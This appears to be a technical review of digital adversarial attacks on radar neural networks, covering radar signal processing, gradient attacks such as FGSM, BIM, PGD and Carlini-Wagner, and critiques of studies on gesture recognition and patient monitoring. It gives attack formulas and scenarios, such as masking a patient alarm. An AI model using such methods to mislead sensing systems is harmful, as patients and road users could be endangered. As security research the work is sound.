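# Digital adversarial perturbations of radar range-Doppler maps, spectra and point clouds

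## Radar data and gradient-based attacks

A radar transmits radio waves and measures the echoes. A processor uses the echoes to calculate an object's distance, direction and speed toward or away from the radar, even at night or in fog. For decades engineers fed these measurements to hand-written detection rules. Many now feed them to neural networks that identify hand gestures, distinguish walking from falling, or draw boxes around cars on a road.

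A digital adversarial perturbation is a change to the stored numbers of a radar measurement, computed to make a network err. The attacker makes the change after the radar receives the echo and before the network processes the data, and keeps it small by some chosen measure. In *TileMask* (2023), Zhu, Miao and colleagues distinguish direct changes to the input data from changes to the physical surroundings, such as the metal tiles they stuck onto a vehicle.

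Almost all methods for computing digital perturbations come from image recognition, where the input is a grid of pixels. A radar map can look like an image, but its cells are computed by a series of Fourier transforms, and some radar networks take inputs that aren't grids, such as point clouds.

### From the echo to the network's input

Most of these radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave radars, which send out chirps, short signals whose frequency rises at a constant rate. *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors* (Iovescu and Rao, 2020), a Texas Instruments white paper, gives the example of a chirp that rises from 77 to 81 GHz in 40 microseconds. The example used here has a slower rise, which gives rounder numbers. The frequency rises by 1 GHz in 50 microseconds, and the radar sends 400 such chirps back to back in a 20-millisecond frame. A car is 30 metres away, 10 degrees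 off to one side, and approaching at 5 metres per second.

The echo returns after 2R/c, where R is the distance and c is the speed of light. For the car, this delay is 0.2 microseconds, during which the outgoing frequency rises by another 4 MHz. A mixer combines the outgoing and incoming signals, and a filter keeps only the difference between their frequencies, which is a steady tone at 4 MHz. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, write this beat frequency as 2RS/c, where S is the slope of the chirp. A car twice as far away would produce a tone at twice the frequency. The receiver samples the mixed signal and stores the samples.

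With several objects in view the mixed signal holds several tones at once, and a Fourier transform over the samples of one chirp pulls them apart. It can separate two tones only if they differ by more than one divided by the chirp's duration. Translated into distance, the limit is

ΔR = c / (2B)

where B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies that the chirp covers. A bandwidth of 1 GHz gives a range resolution of 15 cm, and the 4 GHz of Iovescu and Rao's example gives 3.75 cm. The car at 30 metres lands in about the 200th range cell.

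Velocity shows in the phase of the tone, that is, in where its wave stands when the chirp begins. Between one chirp and the next the car comes a quarter of a millimetre closer. This hardly alters the pitch. But the wavelength at 77 GHz is only 3.9 mm, so the phase turns by 4πvT/λ, about 46 degrees, where v is the radial velocity, T the time from chirp to chirp and λ the wavelength. A second Fourier transform, across the 400 chirps, finds how fast the phase turns in each range cell. Its resolution is

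Δv = λ / (2F)

with F the duration of the whole frame, and 20 milliseconds at 77 GHz give about 0.1 metres per second. There is a ceiling as well. Once the phase turns by more than half a circle between chirps, the transform cannot tell a fast approach from a retreat, and this happens at λ/(4T), here 19.5 metres per second. (The car's motion does shift the tone within a single chirp, by some 2.6 kHz. A range cell is 20 kHz wide, which is why Iovescu and Rao leave the shift out.)

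A radar needs more than one antenna to measure direction. The echo from a car off to one side travels slightly farther to one antenna than to its neighbour, and the phase differs by 2πd·sin(β)/λ, where d is the spacing of the antennas and β the angle. With half a wavelength between antennas and β at 10 degrees, the phase shifts by 31 degrees from each antenna to the next. A third Fourier transform, across the antennas, converts these phase differences into an angle. Its resolution is roughly λ/(Nd) for N antennas. A short tutorial by RF Essentials gives 28.6 degrees for four antennas and 9.5 degrees for twelve; the latter spans five metres at a distance of 30 metres. Radars can get finer resolution from the same number of antennas by pairing every transmitter with every receiver. The sensor in *ACCOR* (2025) has 20 of each and so records 400 channels. Better algorithms also help. *Direction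 of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (Kurtoğlu and Rahman, 2025), a student project on simulated signals, found the Fourier transform the fastest of three methods but by far the coarsest. Even with these improvements, angle remains the coordinate that such a radar resolves least finely.

After the three transforms, the frame is a block of complex numbers, one for each combination of range, velocity and angle, each with a magnitude (how strong the echo is) and a phase. Most of the block is receiver noise, so a radar usually finds objects with a constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector. It slides a window over the range-Doppler map, estimates the noise floor around each cell from nearby cells, and keeps the cell if it stands out far enough. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes the usual preparation for this test, squaring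 the magnitudes and averaging them over the antennas. In *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds*, Alsharif, Gu and colleagues (2026) keep a cell if the ratio of its strength to the estimated noise exceeds a threshold. In their pipeline, the radar computes angles only for the cells that pass and takes the strongest direction for each. The result is a list of points, each with a position, a radial velocity and a strength.

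### What each input keeps and loses

Engineers can stop this chain at any stage and hand the result to a network.

| Input | How it arises | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | The digitised mixed signal, by sample, chirp and antenna | Nothing that the later steps could use |
| Range-Doppler map | Transforms over each chirp and across chirps, then magnitudes combined over the antennas | Direction and phase |
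| Range-azimuth map | Transforms over each chirp and across antennas, then magnitudes | Radial velocity and phase |
| Micro-Doppler spectrogram | Repeated transforms across chirps, over successive short stretches of time, at the target's range | Range, direction and phase |
| Cadence-velocity diagram | Magnitude of a further transform of the spectrogram, along time | Also the moment at which each movement took place |
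| Radar point cloud | Thresholding, then one direction per surviving cell | Every echo below the threshold, and the weaker directions of those above it |

Texas Instruments' *mmWave Fundamentals* (2017) notes that vibrating and rotating objects cause periodic Doppler shifts, and many parts of the human body move in these ways. In a spectrogram, a walking person's torso appears as a fairly steady band, while the legs swing to higher velocities and back with each step. The formula for velocity resolution applies to each time window, so a longer window gives finer velocity resolution but coarser time resolution. A cadence-velocity diagram keeps the rhythm of a movement but not its timing, so an arm that swings once a second appears at 1 Hz wherever in its swing the recording began.

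Researchers disagree about how much information a network loses when it reads the point cloud instead of the spectrum. Sun, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *RadarXFormer* that CFAR removes weak echoes that still carry information, so they feed their network the spectrum from before thresholding. This requires far more data. A full frame with range, azimuth, elevation and velocity takes about 300 MB in K-Radar, a large public dataset of road scenes. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 260 MB and reduce it to 21 MB by keeping only the maximum along the velocity axis in one projection and along the elevation axis in another. Alsharif and colleagues argue for using points. They added neighbouring cells from the spectrum and a summary of the other directions to each point. On a dataset of road scenes, their point-based detector beat networks that read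 the same fraction of the range-Doppler map, provided it kept at least 3.6% of the cells. So part of the loss seems to come from how manufacturers write out the points, and less of it from thresholding itself.

The processing stage also affects how easily an attacker can use gradients. The Fourier transforms are linear and smooth, so a gradient computed at the network's output passes back through them to the raw samples. A threshold is a step function, so a slight change to a cell almost always leaves the point list unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Altering the points directly is simpler than perturbing the data before the threshold, which requires replacing the threshold with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes this technique for input transformations in general.

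### The networks that read radar

Convolutional networks process most dense maps, sliding small learned filters over the grid as they would over a photograph. FFTRadNet, the range-Doppler benchmark in Alsharif and colleagues' comparison, takes the complex-valued map from every receiver, which preserves phase, and learns to convert these maps to range and azimuth. RADE-Net, the 2026 detector by Leitgeb and colleagues, is a convolutional encoder and decoder with attention modules, which give some channels and regions of the map more weight than others. RadarXFormer uses a transformer, an architecture built around attention, to gather features from a radar spectrum and a camera image.

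Point clouds require a different method because a list of points has no neighbouring cells to slide a filter over. The common solution is to arrange the points into a grid, an approach that Sun and colleagues trace to the older and better developed field of lidar. PointPillars divides the ground into upright columns, summarises the points in each with a small network, and runs a convolutional network over the resulting overhead grid. Other detectors work on the point set directly, or convolve only where points exist. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, a review by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lists two radar-only detectors from 2025 that illustrate the range of designs. RadarNeXt is convolutional, while 4DRadDet first groups the points into candidate objects and then uses attention to examine each group.

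Few networks take raw samples as input, because there is so much data. *ACCOR*, which recognises objects inside a closed box, comes close. It applies the range transform and then works in complex numbers throughout, which preserves the phase for the network. Wu and colleagues warn that antenna layout, chirp design and detector settings differ between radars, and that a network trained on one sensor may learn more about that sensor's processing than about radar in general. This warning is relevant to every comparison between experiments.

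### Gradient-based attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has changed slightly, in the worst possible direction, so that a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. "Slightly" requires a perturbation budget, and most budgets use one of two norms. Write x for the original input, a list of n numbers, and δ for the change. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget of ε lets an attacker move every cell by ε at once. An L2 budget can go into a single cell or spread thinly over all of them. (Whether the numbers are powers or decibels alters what either norm means physically.)

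The attacks run a piece of the training procedure in reverse. In training, an algorithm computes how a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the output is, responds to each weight of the network, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss responds to each number of the input, and adjusts the input to increase it. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does this in one step:

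x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered input, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one slope per cell. The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1, and leaves zero slopes at zero. Every cell with a nonzero slope therefore moves by exactly ε, up or down. In their tests on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

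One long step can overshoot, because the slopes change along the way. The basic iterative method, BIM, takes many short ones:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The index k counts the steps, x₀ is the original input, and α is the step size, smaller than ε. After each step, "clip" resets any cell that differs from its original value by more than ε to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but starts at a random point within the budget. For an L2 budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it exceeds ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points with almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no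 attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, so whether the loss is as consistent around a radar map needs to be tested.

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and push the loss as high as they can. The Carlini-Wagner attack, in its L2 form, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

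minimise over w: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The expression ‖x′ − x‖₂² is the squared L2 norm of the change. Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to probabilities, and f falls as the score for t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. The number κ sets the lead beyond which raising the score for t no longer lowers f. With κ at zero, any lead is enough. The attacker searches over w, which has one unconstrained value per cell. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the altered input stays between 0 and 1 for any w. This range suits pixels, but radar data must first be scaled to it. The constant c sets the balance between making the attack succeed and keeping the change small, and the attacker has to find a good value by trial. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations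 in the black-box paradigm* (2020) used 10 rounds of binary search for c with 500 iterations each, which takes up to 5,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

A Carlini-Wagner attack with no cap on perturbation size will nearly always succeed, so its success rate means little without the size of the perturbation it needed. FGSM and PGD set the size in advance, so the success rate is the main result.

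### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a network computed its score by plain weighted addition: multiply each cell xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and sum. Add ε to every cell with a positive weight and subtract ε from every cell with a negative one. No cell has moved by more than ε, yet every cell has pushed the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m

with m for the mean absolute weight. The shift grows with the number of cells, while the L∞ norm stays at ε however many cells there are.

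Suppose an input has 504,000 cells scaled between 0 and 1, the mean absolute weight is 0.001, and ε is 0.003. Each cell then shifts the score by an average of three millionths, and all of them together shift it by about 1.5. In a two-class model that converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, that shift can raise a class's probability from 32% to 68%.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each cell moves up or down by 0.003 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and with equal-sized weights the typical shift is about 0.002, some 700 times smaller than the shift from the coordinated change. A radar network that tolerates receiver noise may therefore still be easy to attack, so testing with random noise is no substitute for testing with gradients. The example also shows how the two norms differ. The coordinated change moves each cell by only 0.003, but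 its L2 norm is about 2.1. A change to a single cell with the same L2 norm would have to move that cell by about twice the width of its permitted interval.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this weighted sum. The success of FGSM, which takes a single straight step, supports their view. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity and found that it fails. A network with piecewise linear units divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear within each. The original images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction did. Adding up small pushes therefore explains why high-dimensional inputs help an attacker, but it predicts poorly how far a given deep network's output will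 move.

### What the attacker knows and what an attack can show

All the formulas above use the gradient, and computing it requires the network's weights. An attack that uses the target's architecture and weights is called a white-box attack. An attacker who lacks them can train another network on similar data, compute the perturbation on that network and apply it to the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks often work, because networks with different architectures and training data tend to misclassify the same altered inputs, but they are usually less effective than white-box attacks. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept an accuracy above 89% against their strongest white-box attacks and above 95% against transfer attacks. For their classifier of small photographs, the accuracies were 46% and 64%.

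Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "no pedestrian". To run a targeted version of FGSM or PGD, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and steps down the gradient instead of up. Targeted attacks are harder, and the difference grows with the number of classes, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which type of attack was used.

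A universal perturbation is a single δ that raises the average loss over many inputs. Radar frames arrive many times a second, so an attacker may not have time to compute a new perturbation for each one, and a perturbation computed for an earlier frame may lose its effect as the scene changes. An attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to every incoming frame. It is less effective than a perturbation computed for a specific frame, because the same pattern has to work for every scene.

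A digital attack assumes that someone can overwrite data between the receiver and the network, for example through malicious software on the radar's processor or access to the cable that carries its data. An attacker with that much access could also replace the whole frame with a recording of an empty road, or bypass the network and forge its output. They would have reason to keep the change small only if something downstream checked the data for tampering. Most digital attacks are therefore not very realistic as threats, and their main use is to measure how easily small changes to the input can mislead the network.

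A successful gradient-based attack proves that at least one change within the budget makes the network err on that input. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such change exists, since a longer run or a better attack might have found one. Even a successful attack doesn't show that an object or a transmitter could produce the change. A real reflector sends back one echo, which reaches every antenna with the matching phase and spreads into neighbouring cells in a pattern fixed by the processing. FGSM doesn't enforce these constraints, so it can raise one cell and lower the next. A transmitter that sends false echoes has more freedom than a reflector, but Zhu and colleagues point out that such attacks require special equipment or synchronisation with the radar to within less than a nanosecond.

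The later in the processing chain an attacker edits the data, the more easily the result can be something no real scene would produce. If the attacker changes the raw samples, the transforms still produce a map that some received signal could have produced. An edited magnitude map may match no signal, and an edited point cloud can contain a point that lies on the side of a parked car but recedes at 15 metres per second.

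## Range-Doppler sequences of hand gestures

A radar in the living room could let people switch on a lamp with a swipe of the hand, without a camera having to film them. The radar records a short series of range-Doppler maps, and a neural network classifies the gesture. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) computed perturbations against three such networks. According to the survey by Han and colleagues, these were the first adversarial attacks on convolutional networks for radar gesture recognition.

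### The recordings and the networks

The recordings come from HARrad, a public data set that the Belgian research centre imec made with a 77 GHz radar. Nine people performed 2,347 gestures: drumming, shaking a hand, swiping left, swiping right, and turning a thumb up or down. A left swipe lasted 1.60 seconds on average and a shake 3.03 seconds, or roughly 24 and 45 frames at the radar's rate of about 15 frames per second.

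The networks need inputs of equal length, so Ozbulak and colleagues set every recording to 50 frames. They kept the middle 50 frames of longer recordings and padded the end of shorter ones with copies of a single frame, the median of the frames in the data set. They chose this frame because it resembles ordinary data and should not favour any gesture. Fifty frames last 3.3 seconds, longer than the average for any of the six gestures, so most recordings contain padding. A gesture of average length needs about 18 padding frames. Each frame has 80 by 126 cells with values between 0 and 1, so each 50-frame input contains 504,000 values.

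They attacked three architectures:

- The 3D-CNN slides its filters over range, velocity and time together. It is small, with about 647,000 trainable weights, and suits cheap household hardware.
- The ResNeXt also convolves over all three dimensions but has 8.1 million weights and takes seven to nine times as long per prediction. It has skip connections, paths that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it back afterwards.
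- The CNN-LSTM applies convolutions to each frame separately. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer then carries information from one frame to the next. This network has 17.8 million weights.

Ozbulak and colleagues trained each architecture twice, once on persons 2, 6, 8 and 9 (1,050 recordings) and once on persons 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 (1,297 recordings), and always tested on people who were not in the training data. Test accuracy was modest, at 74% for the 3D-CNN, 72% for the ResNeXt and 67% for the CNN-LSTM, compared with 17% for guessing. Many recordings were probably close to being misclassified even before any perturbation, which would help an attacker.

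### Limits on the attacker

Ozbulak and colleagues imagine a smart home in which the radar sends its frames to a small server in the house, where a network's output can turn on a light or call an ambulance. They name three entry points for an attacker: the radar as it generates the frames, the link to the server, and the server just before the network receives the frames. In their experiments they edit finished frames, and they leave physical attacks, for example with metal objects near the radar, to future work. Han and colleagues describe a physical attack for Wi-Fi, called WiAdv, which synthesises signals that imitate the motion of a gesture.

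All the attacks were targeted, so each had to produce one chosen wrong gesture. They also had to obey three constraints.

The box constraint limits the values a cell may take. Image attacks usually allow anything from 0 (black) to 1 (white), but radar frames always contain noise, and the values in this data set run only from 0.31 to 0.83. Ozbulak and colleagues kept every altered cell inside that range. This excludes values that no real frame contains but still allows impossible patterns, since a quiet cell may rise to 0.83 while its neighbours don't change.

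The discretisation constraint arises because the frames are stored as greyscale images with 256 levels. An altered value must therefore be a multiple of 1/255, or about 0.0039, and Ozbulak and colleagues rounded any other value to the nearest level. Without this rounding, an attack can appear to succeed with changes too small for the file to store.

The time constraint gave the attacker one second to compute each perturbation, assuming that the frames travel to the network without delay. On one Titan X graphics card, the attacker could run about 200 iterations of the basic iterative method (BIM) against the 3D-CNN in that time, or 72 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Fewer iterations were possible against the slower networks. A faster card would allow more.

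Ozbulak and colleagues give no value for ε, the cap that BIM normally places on the change to each cell. Each BIM step moved a cell by 0.0015, so 200 steps could move it by at most 0.3, more than half the width of the permitted range. In practice, the number of steps and the permitted range limited the perturbation. Its size is therefore a result of these experiments for both BIM and Carlini-Wagner, and has to be read alongside the success rate.

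### White-box and transfer results

The table shows results for the 3D-CNN and the ResNeXt, with 1,000 attempts per row and attack. Each entry lists the success rate, the median L2 norm and the median L∞ norm. "Other people" means that the source and target models were trained on different groups of people.

| Difference between source and target | Source → target | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
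| None (white-box) | 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN | 100%; 0.79; 0.003 | 97%; 0.50; 0.02 |
| None (white-box) | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 100%; 0.19; 0.003 | 99%; 0.17; 0.01 |
| Other people | 3D-CNN → 3D-CNN | 79%; 2.27; 0.006 | 54%; 0.72; 0.02 |
| Other people | ResNeXt → ResNeXt | 35%; 0.24; 0.006 | 31%; 0.20; 0.01 |
| Other architecture | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 35%; 2.24; 0.009 | 30%; 0.92; 0.03 |
| Other architecture | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 28%; 0.24; 0.006 | 27%; 0.22; 0.03 |
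| Both | 3D-CNN → ResNeXt | 30%; 3.12; 0.012 | 21%; 0.87; 0.03 |
| Both | ResNeXt → 3D-CNN | 19%; 0.22; 0.006 | 18%; 0.21; 0.02 |

An attacker who knows the weights almost always succeeds, and needs only very small changes. An L2 norm of 0.79 spread evenly over the 504,000 cells is 0.79/√504,000, or about 0.0011 per cell. That is less than a third of a grey level, so rounding would erase it. If the distances refer to the rounded frames, an L2 norm of 0.79 is enough for about 40,000 cells, 8% of the input, to change by one level each, and the ResNeXt's 0.19 is enough for about 2,300. The L∞ medians for white-box BIM are at the minimum of 0.003 because Ozbulak and colleagues raised any smaller value to that figure, their approximation of one grey level.

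BIM beats Carlini-Wagner in every row, although Carlini-Wagner is the more sophisticated attack. After additional experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues attributed this mainly to the time limit. Carlini-Wagner needs many iterations to find a small perturbation, and 72 is very few compared with the 5,000 gradient computations per image it can use without a time limit. They also set κ to 20, so long after the label had changed, the attack kept working to raise the target's score until it led by 20. The effect is clearest on the CNN-LSTM, the largest of the three networks, where white-box BIM still succeeded every time but Carlini-Wagner's success rate dropped to 84%. Carlini-Wagner's lower success rates are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with more time.

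Which attack makes the smaller change depends on the norm. Against the 3D-CNN, the median Carlini-Wagner perturbation has a lower L2 norm than BIM's (0.50 against 0.79), but its largest change to a single cell is bigger, at 0.02, or about five grey levels. BIM changes cells in equal steps, which keeps the largest change small but makes the total large. Carlini-Wagner can instead make a few big changes in the cells that most affect the classification.

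An attacker without the target's weights does much worse, and how much worse depends on what else is missing. When the 3D-CNN was the source, knowing the target's architecture helped more than knowing its training data. BIM perturbations transferred to a 3D-CNN trained on other people 79% of the time, but to a ResNeXt trained on the same people only 35% of the time. When the ResNeXt was the source, the corresponding rates were 35% and 28%. The 3D-CNN, the smaller network, was also the better source, which helps an attacker with little computing power.

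The lowest rates come from the CNN-LSTM. Perturbations computed on one CNN-LSTM transferred to another, trained on other people, in 13% of BIM attempts and 11% of Carlini-Wagner attempts. CNN-LSTMs are still vulnerable to perturbations from other architectures. Those from the 3D-CNN and the ResNeXt worked on a CNN-LSTM with the same training data in 35% and 38% of BIM attempts, at least as often as perturbations from either of those two models worked on the other. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the low rates to the size of the network, which leaves time for few attack iterations, and they conclude that the LSTM layer adds no security.

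The transfer distances are harder to interpret than the white-box ones because they are medians over successful attempts only. BIM perturbations have a median L2 norm of 0.24 between two ResNeXts and 2.27 between two 3D-CNNs. Ozbulak and colleagues take this as a sign that perturbations generated on a ResNeXt are smaller, and they cite research that links skip connections to the same effect in image networks. The white-box results support this interpretation, since BIM succeeded every time on both networks and needed a quarter of the distance on the ResNeXt. In the transfer results, however, the ResNeXt's perturbations also worked less often, for example 35% of the time between two ResNeXts compared with 79% between two 3D-CNNs. They may have worked only on recordings that were easy to get misclassified, while the larger perturbations from the 3D-CNN also worked on harder ones, which would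 have raised the median.

Two features of the design affect the transfer rates themselves. The two training groups together make up all nine people, so when source and target learned from different groups, every recording belonged to the training data of one of them. Those rows don't measure an attack on a person who is new to both networks. There is also no figure for how often an unaltered recording already received the target label. If a network errs on 28% of recordings and spreads its errors evenly over five wrong gestures, this happens about 6% of the time, which hardly matters beside a success rate of 79% but does matter beside 18%. (Other definitions make the problem worse. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) defines the success rate as one minus the accuracy, so every ordinary mistake counts as a success.)

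### The padding attack

An attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance is not bound by the one-second limit. Ozbulak and colleagues looked for such a perturbation that changes only the padding after the gesture.

The computation starts with unaltered padding. Write X for the frames of a gesture, M for the padding frames that follow, and g for the network's raw score for the target gesture. The attack then repeats four steps:

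1. Join X and M into a 50-frame input and compute the gradient of g with respect to the padding.
2. Find the three padding frames that so far differ least from the original median frame.
3. Change those three frames in the direction that raises g, and leave all others as they are: M ← M + α · K ⊙ ∇g(X, M). Here α is the step size, ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell, and K is a mask with ones in the three chosen frames and zeros elsewhere.
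4. Run the network again, and continue until it outputs the target gesture.

The mask spreads the perturbation over the padding. Without it, the optimisation put nearly all the change into a few frames, and the perturbation didn't reliably alter the prediction. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried choosing more than three frames at a time, with similar results, but three gave the best transfer.

In the white-box setting, the attack succeeded on 84% of recordings for the 3D-CNN, 74% for the ResNeXt and 78% for the CNN-LSTM. Ozbulak and colleagues write that the white-box success rate cannot exceed 80%, which contradicts their own figure of 84%. They are right to expect a ceiling, though, because some recordings, mostly of drumming and shaking, have little or no padding to alter. If the durations of these two gestures follow bell curves with the given averages and standard deviations, about a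 third of the drumming recordings and somewhat more of the shaking recordings last longer than 3.3 seconds. Those recordings make up about 11% of the data set, which gives a rough ceiling of 89%, a more plausible figure than 80%.

The attack often transferred better than BIM. Between ResNeXts trained on different people, its success rate was 51%, compared with 35% for BIM. From the 3D-CNN to a ResNeXt trained on different people, it was 41%, compared with 30%. The largest gain was between CNN-LSTMs trained on different people, where it was 73%, compared with 13%. But its perturbations were also much larger. Between the CNN-LSTMs, the median L2 norm was 3.94, compared with 0.32 for BIM, and in the white-box attack on the 3D-CNN it was 3.34, compared with 0.79. Spread over 18 padding frames, a norm of 3.34 is about 0.008 per cell, or two grey levels. BIM might have transferred just as well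 with perturbations of that size, so the comparison doesn't show that the padding is more vulnerable than the gesture.

Ozbulak and colleagues stress how hard the altered padding is to see, but their general argument about visibility contains an error. They take a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.45, which is visible on a single frame, and divide by 30 to get 0.115 per frame when it is spread over 30 frames. Because the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, they should have divided by the square root of 30, which gives about 0.63 per frame. This is still far below 3.45, but more than five times their figure.

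They also say that an attacker can compute the padding once and reuse it, like a universal perturbation confined to the end of the recording. They give little evidence for this. Their formula optimises the padding for one gesture X, and the success rates summarise 1,000 optimisations. They don't report a separate success rate for one stored padding sequence on recordings that weren't used to compute it.

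The attack would be easy to defend against because software adds the padding, and whoever runs that software knows what every padded cell should contain. They could detect the attack by comparing the padding with the stored median frame, or remove it by overwriting the padding just before the network runs. The result is more informative about the networks, which changed their answers because of frames in which nobody moved.

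### Frame importance and Grad-CAM

BIM and Carlini-Wagner could alter all 50 frames. Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation fell on each frame and found far less on the padding at the end than on the frames with the gesture. They suspected that the attack concentrates on the frames that matter most for the prediction.

To test this, they replaced one frame of a recording with the median frame, ran the network, and measured how much the raw score for the correct gesture changed. They repeated this for each of the 50 frames and took the median change at each position as that frame's importance. The attack had altered the high-importance frames most.

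They then compared each frame's importance with the output of Grad-CAM, a method for marking the parts of an input that raise a network's score for a class. Grad-CAM weights the output of a chosen layer by the gradient of the class's score and keeps the positive part as a heatmap, in this case one per frame. Frames with strong heatmaps tended to be the important ones, and Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM can rank radar frames by their importance for a prediction. This is useful because it is harder for people to judge whether a heatmap has marked the right place on a range-Doppler map than on a photograph.

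Part of the correlation comes from padding. Padding frames are identical to the median frame, so replacing them with it changes nothing and their importance is exactly zero. Gestures start at the first frame and padding comes last, so average importance has to fall toward the end of the sequence. Plotting each gesture separately only reduces this problem, because the lengths of drumming and shaking recordings have a standard deviation of about 14 frames. A stricter test would leave out the padding and compare frames within single recordings. Ozbulak and colleagues call the correlation strong based on plots and report no coefficient.

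The three measures all depend on the network's scores, so some agreement between them is expected. Carlini-Wagner and Grad-CAM both use gradients of those scores, and the replacement test measures the change in one score directly. The frame-by-frame analysis covers only Carlini-Wagner perturbations that transferred between two 3D-CNNs, as 54% of attempts did. It doesn't show that BIM, which gives every cell the same step, favours the same frames.

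The experiment supports only the claim that an attack that tries to keep its L2 norm small puts most of its perturbation where the network's score is sensitive. It doesn't show that unimportant frames are safe, because the padding attack changed the 3D-CNN's answer in 84% of cases using only frames that score zero for importance, though it needed nearly seven times the L2 norm of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. A defence that protected only the frames marked by Grad-CAM would still be vulnerable to the padding attack.

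### Later work on range-Doppler input

These results are best read as a first demonstration, because they come from one radar and nine people, and the networks misclassified at least a quarter of unaltered test gestures. No replication on range-Doppler gesture sequences seems to have followed. The closest later work, *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026), uses similar data but studies a different attack. Its radar system turns echoes into sequences of range-Doppler images and uses a CNN-LSTM to recognise activities with 96.43% accuracy. The attacker falsifies training labels and leaves the measurements alone, so the experiments don't show how such a network responds to gradient-based perturbations. Running BIM against that network would help show how far the small distances found by Ozbulak and colleagues depend on weak classifiers.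 *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) addresses robustness directly, but for networks that use micro-Doppler data.

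## Micro-Doppler spectrograms of human activity

Radar networks also recognise whole-body activities such as walking or falling, for which they usually need only velocity over time. In *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020) describe what they believe is the first adversarial attack on such a Doppler-based system. Two Doppler sensors monitor a hospital patient, and a small convolutional network classifies the patient as walking in the room, lying on the bed, turning on the bed, or having no vital signs. An attacker who made the network classify a patient with no vital signs as lying on the bed could prevent an alarm.

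The network takes a series of 256 samples of the sensor output as input, without converting them to a spectrogram. Yang and colleagues had 42 recordings of 1,200 samples each and used half of them for testing. They ran untargeted white-box versions of FGSM, BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Because the signals differ greatly in amplitude, they set a separate bound ε for each activity. The table compares each bound with the standard deviation of the corresponding signal.

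| Activity | ε | ε relative to the signal's standard deviation | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 1.70 | 36% | 97% | 39% | 11% | 15% |
| Walking in room | 4.23 | 34% | 87% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| Turning on bed | 25.43 | 15% | 91% | 70% | 56% | 42% |
| Lying on bed | 1.70 | 4% | 93% | 71% | 69% | 69% |

Yang and colleagues report that BIM lowers accuracy by as much as 85%, a figure that applies only to "no vital signs". Averaged over the four activities, accuracy falls from 92% to 42%. They call all the perturbations small and point out that even the largest bound is less than 1.5% of the signal's range. But the range depends on a few extreme values. Some of the bounds are large relative to the signal's ordinary variation, and BIM lowers accuracy most where they are largest. The differences between activities may therefore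 come mainly from the choice of ε.

The 19,845 test windows also come from only 21 recordings and overlap almost completely, since each starts one sample after the last. Yang and colleagues seem to have perturbed each window separately, so a sample that belongs to 256 windows could need 256 different altered values. An attacker could supply those only after the software has cut the signal into windows. The system can also decide by majority vote over all the windows of a recording, but Yang and colleagues don't report how accurate that vote is under attack. It might still be correct for a patient lying in bed, since the attack leaves 69% of those windows correctly classified.

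### PGD on complex spectrograms

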